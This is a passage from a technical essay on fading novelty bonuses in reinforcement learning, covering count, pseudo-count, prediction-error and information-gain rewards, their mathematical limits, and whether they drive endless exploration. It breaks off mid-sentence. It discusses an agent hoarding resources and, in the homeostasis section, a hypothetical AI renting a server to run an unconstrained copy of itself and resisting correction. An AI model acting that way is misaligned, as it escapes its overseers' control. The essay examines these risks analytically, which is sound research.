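# Novelty Rewards That Fade With Familiarity, and Whether They Make Bounded Agents Open-Ended

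## Rewards that fade with familiarity, and the question they raise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In many systems, the designer sets a task reward for the outcome they want, such as a won game, and the agent's own software adds an intrinsic reward, which it computes from the agent's experience without reference to the task. A common intrinsic reward is the novelty bonus, which is higher for unfamiliar situations than for familiar ones.

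The bonus for any one situation shrinks with repetition. This resembles the hedonic treadmill, the claim in psychology that people return to a baseline of satisfaction after gains and so keep wanting more. The resemblance matters most for an agent whose task reward can run out, which one would otherwise expect to finish its task and stop. A fading bonus might keep it moving on to new situations indefinitely and gathering resources to reach them.

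### A robot on a small floor

Take a floor of 25 cells, five by five, with a robot in the bottom-left corner. The cell where the robot stands is the state. Its actions are one step north, south, east or west, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. The top-right cell yields a task reward of 1 the first time the robot enters it, and every other step yields 0. (Strictly, the state must then also record whether the robot has already collected the reward. The same complication comes back, on a larger scale, with novelty bonuses.)

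A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "go east until the wall, then north". To compare policies, the agent weighs early rewards against late ones using the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the agent at the start multiplies a reward on the eighth move by 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and one on the twentieth move by about 0.14. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on, and the agent tries to find a policy that makes this as large as possible. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, give the general version, in which chance may also affect the next state and the reward. Their agent does not know these probabilities in advance and must estimate them by acting.

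Random search works poorly with a reward like this one. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, only 70 take the robot straight to the goal, about one in a thousand. On a grid of 25 cells, the robot will still reach the goal by chance fairly soon. With a locked door, a key in another room and a few traps that end the run, it may never get there. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains that reinforcement learning works well when random sequences of actions easily find rewards, and tends to fail when rewards are sparse. Its main example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where even an optimal player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Until the agent gets its first reward, every policy it tries earns zero, so it has nothing to learn from.

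A designer could add small rewards by hand, one for the key and one for the door, but for most tasks that is impractical. The novelty bonus is a general-purpose substitute. At each step the agent trains on

r = e + β·i

where e is the task reward, i the intrinsic reward and β a positive number that sets the weight of the second against the first. This is the form in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), and most of the literature uses it or something close to it. The methods differ in how they compute i.

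### Formulas for the bonus, and what makes each one fade

The oldest approach is to count. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the count bonus is

β/√N(s)

so a first visit earns β, a fourth visit half of that and a hundredth visit a tenth. The square root comes from statistics: the uncertainty of an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to learn about the state. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, write out how Strehl and Littman's algorithm uses it:

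V(x) = max over actions a of [ R̂(x,a) + γ·E[V(x′)] + β/√N(x,a) ]

The value of a state x is the largest sum any available action gives of the estimated reward, the discounted value of the next state x′, and the bonus. The count here is kept for each action in each state, which is slightly finer than counting states alone. Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a bonus at the far end of the floor raises the value of the cells that lead there, so the robot has a reason to cross familiar ground.

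A bonus can also fade too quickly. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes the decaying bonus as temporary encouragement, meant to make the agent visit a state often enough to gather sufficient samples and then lose interest.

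A stricter version of the count bonus gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to a state and 0 for every later visit. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) call this the salesman reward, after the travelling salesman who must visit every city. They note that the square-root form, by contrast, would reach zero only after infinitely many visits.

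Training usually consists of many episodes, each running from a starting position to some end point, and a designer can count visits over the agent's whole lifetime or only within the current episode. A bonus based on lifetime counts fades for good, while an episodic bonus fades within an episode and returns to full strength at the start of the next. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) gives a simple case where this choice decides the outcome. There are many corridors, only one has a reward at its end, and each episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. Under an episodic bonus, every corridor has the same bonus each time, so the agent has no reason to try a different one. Under a lifetime bonus, the bonus shrinks in the corridor the agent knows, so the agent moves on to the next.

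Counting breaks down when the state is a camera image or a game screen, since hardly any image occurs twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which carries over between similar states. Their agent trains a density model, a statistical model that assigns each possible screen a probability on the basis of the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If these numbers came from ordinary counting, with N̂ past occurrences among n̂ observations, then ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving the two equations gives

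N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

A screen whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03 has a pseudo-count of 1.94, as if the agent had seen it about twice. The bonus is β/√(N̂ + 0.01). Bellemare and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the 0.01 caps the bonus at 0.5 for a new screen.

This bonus fades because each further look at a familiar screen shifts the model's estimate less than the last one did. That holds only if the model learns more and more slowly. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) makes this requirement of the theory explicit. If the model instead always moves its estimate by a fixed fraction α towards the latest observation, the pseudo-count formula reduces to N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α. With α at 0.01, a screen that takes up one per cent of the agent's time keeps a pseudo-count of about 1 however often it appears, and its bonus stops falling. If the agent stays away from the screen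 for a while, ρ drops and the bonus rises again.

Other designs do without counts and reward the agent for errors of prediction. Pathak and colleagues introduced an influential one in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). It uses a forward model, a neural network that takes the current state and action and predicts the next state. Predicting every pixel would be hopeless, so another network first compresses each state s into a list of features φ(s). The training of that network favours features from which one can work out which action led from one state to the next, so scenery that the agent's actions do not bear on tends to drop out. Up to a constant factor, and in the notation of Oh, Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, the intrinsic reward is

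‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

the squared distance between the predicted features, φ̂, and the real ones.

The error shrinks as the model trains on what the agent has seen, but too little training is only one source of error. Burda and colleagues list three more: the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or be too simple, and the training procedure may fail to find the best model available. Error from these sources may persist however much experience the agent gains. For example, a forward model that predicts fair coin flips, coded as 0 or 1, does best by always guessing 0.5, and its squared error then stays at 0.25. The standard illustration is the noisy TV, a screen of random static that an agent can watch indefinitely while still collecting a bonus. One remedy is to reward the drop in error from one observation to the next, which goes to zero both for static and for anything the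 model has mastered. Burda and colleagues object that this tends to require a lot of computation.

Their own solution, random network distillation, sets the agent's software a prediction problem with no randomness in it. A target network f, with random weights that never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ trains to imitate it on the observations the agent collects, and the bonus is the imitation error,

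‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The outputs of f are meaningless, but a large error in f̂'s prediction of them still indicates an unfamiliar observation, because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs like those they trained on. Since f is fixed and f̂ can have the same architecture, this avoids errors caused by randomness in the target or by a model too simple to match it.

This bonus can also fade too much, because a sufficiently good imitator would match f everywhere, including on observations the agent has never made. Burda and colleagues argue that ordinary training methods do not overgeneralise in this way. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) calls it a serious drawback that the signal disappears as the imitator adapts. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it, partly so that one can calculate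 how the bonus converges.

With all these rewards, the same cell gives different rewards on different visits, and nothing in the cell shows why. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees of reinforcement learning assume the reward rule doesn't change. They fix this by adding the visit counts to the state, so the robot's state becomes its cell plus a list of 25 counts, and the bonus is again a fixed function of the state. The robot then never returns to an earlier state, even if it stands still, because every step raises some count. So to decide whether an agent has come to rest, we must look only at its position and surroundings and leave out the visit counts.

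### Bounded, bounded in total, satiable

Whether a fading reward leaves an agent with an endless appetite depends on what "limited reward" means, and three properties are easy to confuse.

A reward is bounded per step if it can never exceed a fixed size at any step. The count bonus never exceeds β and the first-visit bonus never exceeds 1, but a prediction error has no upper limit unless the designer sets one. With discounting, a bound on each reward also bounds the discounted total. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Strehl and Littman assume, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. But an agent reaches 100 only by collecting the full reward at every step forever, and the bound gives it no reason to stop.

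A reward is bounded in total if its undiscounted sum over all time has an upper limit. On the 25-cell floor, the first-visit bonus can add up to at most 25.

A reward is satiable if the agent can reach a condition in which it has no more reward to gain. The robot's task reward is satiable because the robot can gain no more of it after entering the goal cell. A reward can have a bounded total without being satiable. For example, if the first new cell in an endless corridor gives a reward of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 1, but the agent can always gain more by entering the next new cell.

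| Reward | Bounded per step | Bounded in total | Satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for first reaching the goal | yes | yes | yes |
| First-visit bonus, 25 cells | yes | yes | yes |
| First-visit bonus, endless floor | yes | no | no |
| Count bonus β/√N, 25 cells | yes | no | no |
| Halving payments, endless corridor | yes | yes | no |

The two first-visit rows have the same formula, so whether a novelty bonus is satiable depends on both the formula and the world. Ady and colleagues describe something similar in human curiosity. Curiosity about a particular question ends with the answer, whereas food and money keep motivating the same act. Their imaginary reader never rereads the solution to a mystery, but goes straight back to the bookshop for another book.

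### Open-ended behaviour

Behaviour is open-ended when the agent keeps leaving the familiar for as long as it can reach anything unfamiliar. An agent can keep moving without meeting this condition. For example, a robot rewarded with the count bonus may circle its 25 cells forever, always heading for the one it has visited least, without finding anything new after the first few dozen moves.

Researchers on open-endedness, a field with roots in artificial life and the study of evolution, also use "open-ended" in another sense. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of things it produces both novel and learnable. Both conditions concern ℓ(t,T), the observer's error in predicting the T-th product after studying the first t. Novelty means that for any fixed t, and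 any later product T, there is a still later product T′ with a larger expected error ℓ(t,T′). Learnability means that studying more of the sequence always lowers the expected error on what comes after. A noisy TV fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned that the static is uniform, no later picture is harder to predict than an earlier one. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt this definition and mention others that emphasize growing complexity or search without an end goal.

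A system can be open-ended in either sense without being open-ended in the other. A robot that walks outward forever over an endless blank floor behaves open-endedly but makes nothing that would interest an observer. AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself, trained to win games and had no novelty bonus. Hughes and colleagues still count it as open-ended because human players kept being surprised by its successive policies and learning from them. The treadmill question is about behaviour, so a system that meets the observer's test is not by itself evidence either way.

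### The treadmill hypothesis as three claims

The hypothesis is that the agent never rests because the reward for each state fades, and that never resting leads it to acquire resources. But an agent could come to rest even though its rewards fade, or never rest and still not acquire resources.

The first claim concerns only the reward. It fails for a given design if a state that the agent knows thoroughly keeps giving reward, or starts giving it again. The noisy TV is such a state for a forward model. A per-episode count resets at the start of each episode, so every familiar state gives reward again. Ady and colleagues recall an early agent, Dyna-Q+, whose bonus for a state grew with the time since the last visit. The claim is therefore true by construction for a lifetime count, but has to be checked separately for every other design.

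An agent would refute the second claim if its bonus faded as intended and it stopped exploring while unfamiliar states were still within reach. This could happen if the task rewards staying put and the bonus shrinks until it no longer outweighs that reward. It could also happen through a fault in the search, such as detachment, which Ady and colleagues describe as an agent using up the bonus along the edge of the known region without ever stepping beyond it. They add that the agent can receive a bonus for a state only after observing it, so the bonus rewards places already seen and draws the agent to unseen ones only indirectly. An agent that stops because it has exhausted a small world does not contradict the claim, which covers only agents with something unfamiliar left to reach, but it does limit how much the claim predicts.

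To test the third claim, the robot needs something to acquire. Suppose the floor is endless, each move uses one unit of charge, and batteries are scattered around. Charge is now an instrumental goal, something worth pursuing because it helps the robot obtain reward later. The claim predicts that the robot will build up a store of charge, since more charge brings more new cells within range. The claim would be refuted if the robot kept reaching new cells but never took more charge than its next trip required, even where a bigger store would have let it reach more of the floor.

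Seeing a robot pick up batteries is not enough to confirm the claim, because holding a battery for the first time is a new state and earns a novelty bonus. That motive should disappear after a few batteries, while the motive to collect them for their charge should last as long as charge limits where the robot can go. The fading of the bonus must also cause the hoarding. If a robot with an ordinary, insatiable task reward and no novelty bonus hoards just as many batteries, the hoarding is not evidence that fading rewards cause it.

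## How much novelty reward a world can supply: the mathematical results

A bonus that fades at every state can still add up to a large sum if the agent has enough states to visit or enough time to revisit them. How large the sum can get depends on the formula and the world, and theorists have proved limits for the common formulas. Most of these limits were proved for a different purpose, in the study of reinforcement learning agents that add the bonus to their value estimates so that they err on the side of optimism about actions they have seldom tried. The total bonus over a run then limits how much task reward the agent can lose through its optimism. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) describes the tension between making the bonus large enough to keep an action's estimated value above its true value and keeping it small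 wherever the agent has already explored well.

### A room of 100 cells and an endless corridor

An agent that earns a bonus of β the first time it visits each state can earn at most βS in a world with S states, however long it runs.

The count bonus takes a little more work. Suppose the agent makes T visits in all, of which N are to state s. That state contributes

β(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N)

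Each term 1/√j is at most 2(√j − √(j−1)), and in the sum of these differences everything cancels except 2√N. So a state with N visits contributes at most 2β√N. Because a square root grows more and more slowly, an extra visit adds most in a state that has had few, and the sum over all states is largest when each has an equal share of T/S visits. That makes S·2β√(T/S), or

total bonus over T steps ≤ 2β√(ST)

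*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves a bound of the same order for an agent that repeatedly chooses among a fixed number of actions.

For a room of 100 cells and β = 1, the table compares a robot that visits all the cells equally often with one that never leaves its corner.

| Steps | Total bonus, 100 cells visited evenly | Average per step | Limit 2√(ST) | Total bonus, standing in one cell |
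|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,859 | 0.19 | 2,000 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 19,854 | 0.02 | 20,000 | 1,999 |

A run 100 times as long yields only about ten times as much novelty reward. The total has no upper limit, but the average per step approaches zero.

The last column matters for the treadmill hypothesis. The total also grows without limit for a robot that stands still, so we can't infer whether an agent moves from its ability to collect unlimited novelty reward. The difference between the bonuses within its reach gives the robot a reason to move. After 100 visits to its corner and none to the neighbouring cell, the robot can collect about 0.1 by staying or about 1 by moving. Once it has visited every cell about 100 times, a cell with one fewer visit than another offers only about 0.0005 more. At 10,000 visits each, the difference is about half a millionth, so the robot still has a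 reason to keep circling, but a very weak one.

The number of large bonuses in the room is also limited. A cell gives a bonus of 0.1 or more only on its first 100 visits, so the 100 cells can give at most 10,000 bonuses of that size. In general, for any threshold Γ, at most S(β/Γ)² bonuses can be Γ or larger. An agent could delay some of them by leaving part of the room unvisited, but it couldn't increase their number.

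Other formulas change the total, but in a finite room the average reward per step still falls to zero under all of them. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the count bonus with N in place of √N. With this bonus, the robot that visits evenly collects about 519 in 10,000 steps and 979 in a million. The total still grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of time. With β/N², the total could never exceed about 1.65βS.

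In an endless corridor, by contrast, a robot that keeps walking forward enters a new cell at every step and earns β each time, under either the first-visit bonus or the count bonus. With β = 1, it earns a million over a million steps, an average of 1 per step. No policy can do better, because no step can give more than β. So for a robot with no other reward, walking forward forever is optimal at any discount factor. The longer it stops, the more reward per step it gives up, because the bonus for staying put keeps shrinking while the bonus for entering the next cell does not.

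With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted value of all future bonuses is at most 100 times the largest bonus the robot can still get. In the corridor, that value is 100 at the start and still 100 after a million steps. In the room, it is at most about 10 once the robot has visited every cell 100 times, and at most 1 after 10,000 visits to each.

The bound 2β√(ST) is consistent with the corridor but gives no information about it. No bonus exceeds β, so any agent's total is at most βT, and the square-root bound is lower than that only when T is more than four times S. In a finite world with ten million states, a run of ten million steps can therefore be just like a walk down the corridor.

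### Worlds described by features

These results treat every cell as wholly new on the first visit. Many agents instead describe a state by a list of d features φ, so that experience in one state carries over to similar ones. The matching bonus is

β·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over all past visits

Here I is the identity matrix, and Λ is a d-by-d matrix that records how much experience the agent has in each direction of the feature space. If the agent has seen only one feature vector, of length 1, and has seen it n times, the bonus for that vector is β/√(1 + n). The bonus for a vector of the same length at right angles to it is still β. If every state has its own feature, set to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, then d equals S and the formula reduces to β/√(1 + N), which is almost the ordinary count bonus.

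The limit on the total comes from a result that the literature calls the elliptical potential lemma. Let u be the square of the bonus at a given step, with β set to 1. If every feature list has length at most 1, then over T steps

u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T ≤ 2d·log(1 + T/d)

with the natural logarithm. The proof follows the determinant of Λ, a single number that measures the agent's experience in all directions at once. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* explains, each visit multiplies the determinant by 1 + u, so a surprising visit makes it jump and a familiar one hardly changes it. For u between 0 and 1, u is at most 2·log(1 + u), so the sum of all the u's is at most twice the logarithm of the final determinant. That determinant cannot grow very fast. Each visit adds at most 1 to the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ, which is therefore at most d + T at the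 end, and the determinant is largest when this sum is equally divided among the d directions. Its value is then (1 + T/d)ᵈ, which gives the lemma.

To get from squares to the bonuses themselves, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is

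total bonus over T steps ≤ β·√(2dT·log(1 + T/d))

The number of states no longer appears in the bound. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* explains that a d-dimensional space has only finitely many "different directions", so the agent must before long go in directions it already knows. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) calls this a classic "pigeonhole" argument, with roots in papers by Lai and co-authors from 1979 and 1982. The argument also works when the bonus is updated with some delay. The agent in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) keeps its bonuses fixed until the determinant has doubled, and the same Cauchy–Schwarz step still limits their sum.

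Suppose now that the endless corridor has painted walls, and every colour is a mixture of red, green and blue. The robot's only features are these three amounts, scaled so that the vector they form has length at most 1. With d = 3 and β = 1, the total bonus over a million steps is at most about 8,700, an average of less than 0.01 per step. The robot still enters a new cell at every step, but its bonus fades almost to nothing.

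The limit on length is necessary. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) gives a more general version of the lemma, in which the lists have length at most L and the matrix starts from λI:

sum of min(1, u) ≤ 2d·log(1 + TL²/(λd))

A larger L weakens the bound, and without a limit L there is no bound. If a robot has a single feature that doubles at every step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), each new value is larger than all the earlier ones combined, and the bonus settles at about 1.7β instead of fading. If the feature instead counts the cells from the start, the bonus fades, because position 1,001 is not very different from positions the robot already knows.

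The same paper uses its lemma to limit how many data points can have a bonus above a chosen threshold. The finding from the room of 100 cells therefore extends to an endless world. If the number of features is fixed and their length is limited, only finitely many bonuses can exceed any given size.

### Rewards for information

A designer can also reward the agent for what it learns. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, define an agent whose only goal is to gather as much information as possible about an unknown world. The agent starts with a countable list of possible worlds (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and a prior, which gives each world a probability. After every observation, it uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities into its posterior.

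The entropy of a set of probabilities w is −Σ w·log₂ w, in bits. It is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when two worlds are equally likely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines information gain as the entropy before some observations minus the entropy after them. Writing H₀ for the entropy of the prior and H₁, H₂ and so on for the entropy after each step, the total gain is

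(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

Since entropy cannot be negative, the total is at most H₀, the entropy of the prior. A single step can give a negative gain, because an unexpected observation may leave the agent less certain than before, but the expected gain of a step is never negative.

Some designs instead measure the distance between the old and new probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its expected value is the same, so the limit holds for the expected total, but a single run can exceed it. Suppose the agent considers two worlds, gives one a probability of 0.001, and then discovers it is in that one. Its reward is about 10 bits, although the entropy of its prior was only about 0.011 bits.

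If each of the 100 cells has a coin under a cup, and the robot's prior treats heads and tails as equally likely for every coin, the prior has an entropy of 100 bits. The robot gains one bit the first time it looks under each cup and nothing afterwards, so the information reward is satiable, whereas the count bonus in the same room never quite reaches zero. If the robot knows from the start that there are no coins and what every cell looks like, the information reward is zero from the first step. It is also zero in an endless corridor that the robot already knows to be blank, where the count bonus would give β per step forever.

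However, the entropy of the prior can be infinite. If every cell of an endless corridor holds a coin, the robot gains one bit per step for as long as it walks. A prior over a countable list of worlds can also have infinite entropy if it spreads its probability thinly enough. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the value of seeking information may not converge when there is no time limit, and that either discounting or a prior with finite entropy prevents this.

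If the unknown quantity is continuous, no countable list covers the possibilities. An agent that tosses a coin of unknown bias can keep estimating the bias more precisely, and its total information grows without limit, roughly as half the logarithm of the number of tosses. The n-th toss adds an amount on the order of 1/n. Caron and colleagues recall a result of Bellemare and colleagues that counts and pseudo-counts can be interpreted as the information gain of an agent with a density model. But the usual count bonus shrinks as 1/√n, much more slowly than the information gained per toss, so the agent keeps earning a noticeable bonus long after it has stopped learning much.

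Caron and colleagues also prove that information-gain bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how the world works and what rewards it gives. Noise can keep other bonuses from fading. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that a rich enough noise generator can trap an agent that seeks improbable observations. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent, by contrast, does not treat noise as information.

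A limited supply of information can also bring exploration to an end. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that, for an agent that explores more often the more it expects to learn, the exploration probability falls to zero with probability 1. The proof shows that a power of the exploration probability has a finite expected sum over all time. The sum itself is therefore finite with probability 1, so the exploration probability can exceed any given positive value only finitely many times.

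### The alarm environment

The amount of novelty reward a world can supply does not determine what an agent will do to collect it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a small world in which an agent that maximizes its count bonus avoids the most informative action.

The world is a machine with a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent has three buttons, one for inspection and two for play, and its first press permanently sets the machine's mode. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Either play button keeps the display on but reveals nothing about the alarm's future. From then on, the agent observes the display and the alarm on alternate steps. Every observation is one of four labels, 0 to 3. A dark display always gives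 0. In play mode, the display gives a label from either the pair 0 and 1 or the pair 2 and 3, depending on which button the agent presses, and each label in the pair is equally likely. In both modes, the alarm gives 1 when it rings and 0 otherwise.

Viteri and colleagues call one policy better at exploring than another if its history can substitute for the other's, but not the reverse. By this definition, inspecting is strictly better than playing. An agent that has inspected knows the rule the display follows, so it can simulate what the display would have shown, and it hears the alarm anyway. An agent that chose to play cannot work out the answer inspection would have given. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring, and any method of guessing will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of those two cases.

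The count bonus for a label is 1/√(N + 1), where N is how often the label has occurred before. There are four labels, so the general bound 2β√(ST) becomes 4√H over H steps. An agent that inspects gets the label 0 every time, except possibly for the answer at the start and the single ring of the alarm, so its total is at most 2√H + 2. An agent that always presses the second play button also gets many 2s and 3s, and collects at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. At 64 steps, this lower bound is about 18.3, while the inspecting agent collects at most 18. At 10,000 steps, the agent that plays collects at least 278 and the one that inspects at most 202. So for every horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count bonus skips the inspection. The proof uses 64 for convenience, and the true threshold may be lower.

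This preference for play vanishes if the agent adds up its bonus over an unlimited future. Even a history of one label repeated H times gives at least √H, so every policy's total lies between √H and 4√H. As H grows, every total goes to infinity and every average per step goes to zero. An agent that maximised either limit would have no reason to prefer one policy to another, just as infinite totals did not distinguish the circling robot from the stationary one in the room of 100 cells. Anyone who argues that the count bonus produces restless behaviour therefore has to specify the period over which the agent adds up its reward.

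A reward for information does better here, though it also produces a tie in the limit. The prior gives a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings and halves the remaining probability with each further step of delay, so its entropy is 2 bits. An agent that maximises information gain inspects at every finite horizon and at every discount factor below 1. But over an unlimited future without discounting, every policy expects exactly 2 bits, because an agent that skips the inspection still grows ever more certain, on average, by watching the alarm. The tie requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that with a finite number of possible worlds, each with nonzero prior probability, the better explorer always expects strictly more total information.

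Rewards for simply changing beliefs are less reliable. In another of their examples, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one after another and never the fourth. The reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once gives 1.875, while learning three in sequence gives 1 for each, for a total of 3. The agent gets more reward for learning three bits than for learning all four because the formula rewards several small revisions more than one large one.

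Viteri and colleagues calculate which policies would maximise each reward in worlds whose rules are given, and they say explicitly that they are not making a claim about performance in training. An agent in training might try the inspection button many times before it settled on play, or might never find the optimal policy. The alarm environment is also specially constructed so that the first press is irreversible. If the agent could inspect and then turn the display back on, the count bonus would give it little reason to avoid inspection. Still, the example shows that the optimal policy for collecting a fading bonus can lead an agent to learn less than the alternative would, because the bonus measures variety in the labels.

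### What counts as a state

In a finite world, the first-visit bonus runs out, and so does the information reward if the prior has finite entropy. The count bonus never runs out, but it eventually stays below any given positive size. In an endless corridor, the first-visit and count bonuses can both stay at or above β forever. Whether a world is finite, and how large it is, depends on what the agent treats as a state.

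Adding a panel of 20 switches to one corner of the room gives it 100 × 2²⁰ states, or about 105 million, if a state is a cell together with the settings of all the switches. A robot can stay at the panel and flip one switch per step in an order that never repeats a combination of settings, so it finds a new state at every step for just over a million steps. With β = 1, it collects a total reward of one million in a million steps, the same as in the endless corridor.

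The same room can also be described by 120 features, one for each cell and one for each switch. No feature vector has length greater than √21, so if the bonus is capped at 1 per step, the general form of the lemma limits the average bonus over the million steps to about 0.054. The only change is that the agent no longer treats an unfamiliar combination of familiar switches as entirely new.

With pseudo-counts, the density model determines which screens share a count, and the designer may not know the grouping in advance. All these limits depend on the bonus formula staying fixed throughout the run, so a training method that rescales the bonus can remove them.

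States can also be defined so finely that the bonus never fades. Creus Castanyer and colleagues added the visit counts to the state but still computed the bonus from the original states. If they had computed it from the enlarged states, every step would have counted as a new state. Likewise, if the state includes the date and time, a robot that never moves enters a new state at every tick of the clock and collects the full bonus each time.

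## Adding a novelty bonus to a reward that can be satisfied

The limits so far apply to the novelty bonus alone, but the treadmill hypothesis is about an agent that also has a task reward. We therefore need to know what the robot does once it finishes its task and only the bonus is left.

### Rewards with a set point

Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and water content within narrow limits, which biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a reward. They call the ideal internal state the set point and the distance from it the drive, D. If an outcome changes the internal state from H to H + K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

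r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The general formula for D covers several variables at once. With one variable and squared distance, an animal that is three units short of food gets a reward of 9 − 4 = 5 for the first unit, 3 for the second and 1 for the third. A fourth unit takes it past the set point and gives −1. At the set point the animal can gain no more reward, so the reward is satiable as long as the internal state doesn't change. In a living body the state does change, because hunger returns.

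Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its deviations as small as possible. Along any path that ends at the set point, the discounted sum of rewards is

D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of the deviations along the way)

where H₀ is the starting state. The first term is fixed, so the agent can do better only by reducing the second. The proof needs a discount factor below 1. With γ = 1 the second term vanishes, and a path that passes through a life-threatening deviation earns as much as the direct one. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk in the hills, where the ups and downs always add up to the difference in height between start and finish.

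They name novelty as an example of a reward that their theory does not yet cover, because no bodily variable corresponds to it.

### The case for goals that can be finished

Roland Pihlakas, who builds AI safety benchmarks, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that designers should give artificial agents goals of this kind. His simplest version is a penalty for each objective i,

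−wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

where xᵢ is the current value, xᵢ* the target and wᵢ a weight. An agent that should make 100 paperclips loses reward for making 90 and also for making 110. Pihlakas expects such an agent to stop and stay idle once all its targets are met, which limits the damage it can do. Because the penalty grows with the square of the deviation, the agent also has little reason to perfect one objective while another is far off target. And since designers can change the targets, he thinks the agent has less reason to resist correction than one that maximises a single quantity forever. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* makes a similar argument: if an objective is bounded and fairly easy to achieve, the agent has much less incentive to seek power.

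A commenter on Pihlakas's post doubts that the agent would stop. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin, but it might rent a server and run a copy of itself that doesn't find actions unpleasant. The copy would then keep working to raise the probability that the number stays at 100. Pihlakas replies that such a copy would not be free, and that an agent with several objectives would have to count the harm the copy did to the others. He calls homeostasis necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent. His reply works only if the designer has included the objectives that the copy would harm. The objection also shows that an agent has "nothing left to gain" only if it is sure that its target is met and will stay met.

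In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that an agent with a satisfiable reward would become idle. A body decays unless the agent maintains it, so they argue that an agent that can die must also preserve its ability to meet its future needs. Their proposal is theoretical and concerns agents whose set point keeps moving out of reach. An agent with a stable target might still rest if nothing else in its reward led it to act.

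### One set point and one bonus

Suppose a robot should keep its temperature x at x* = 20 degrees, and it takes on the temperature of whatever cell it enters. Its reward at each step is

−(x − x*)² + β/√N(s)

where N(s) includes the current visit. At 20 degrees the first term is zero and also flat, meaning that a small move in either direction costs almost nothing. A deviation of 0.1 degrees costs 0.01, and one of 0.01 degrees costs 0.0001. For small moves around the set point, the bonus alone decides what the robot does.

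The robot has a home cell at exactly 20 degrees, which it has visited 10,000 times. With β = 1, staying there gives a bonus of 0.01. A cell it has never entered, at a distance of d degrees from the target, gives 1 − d². If the robot looks only one step ahead, it prefers the new cell whenever

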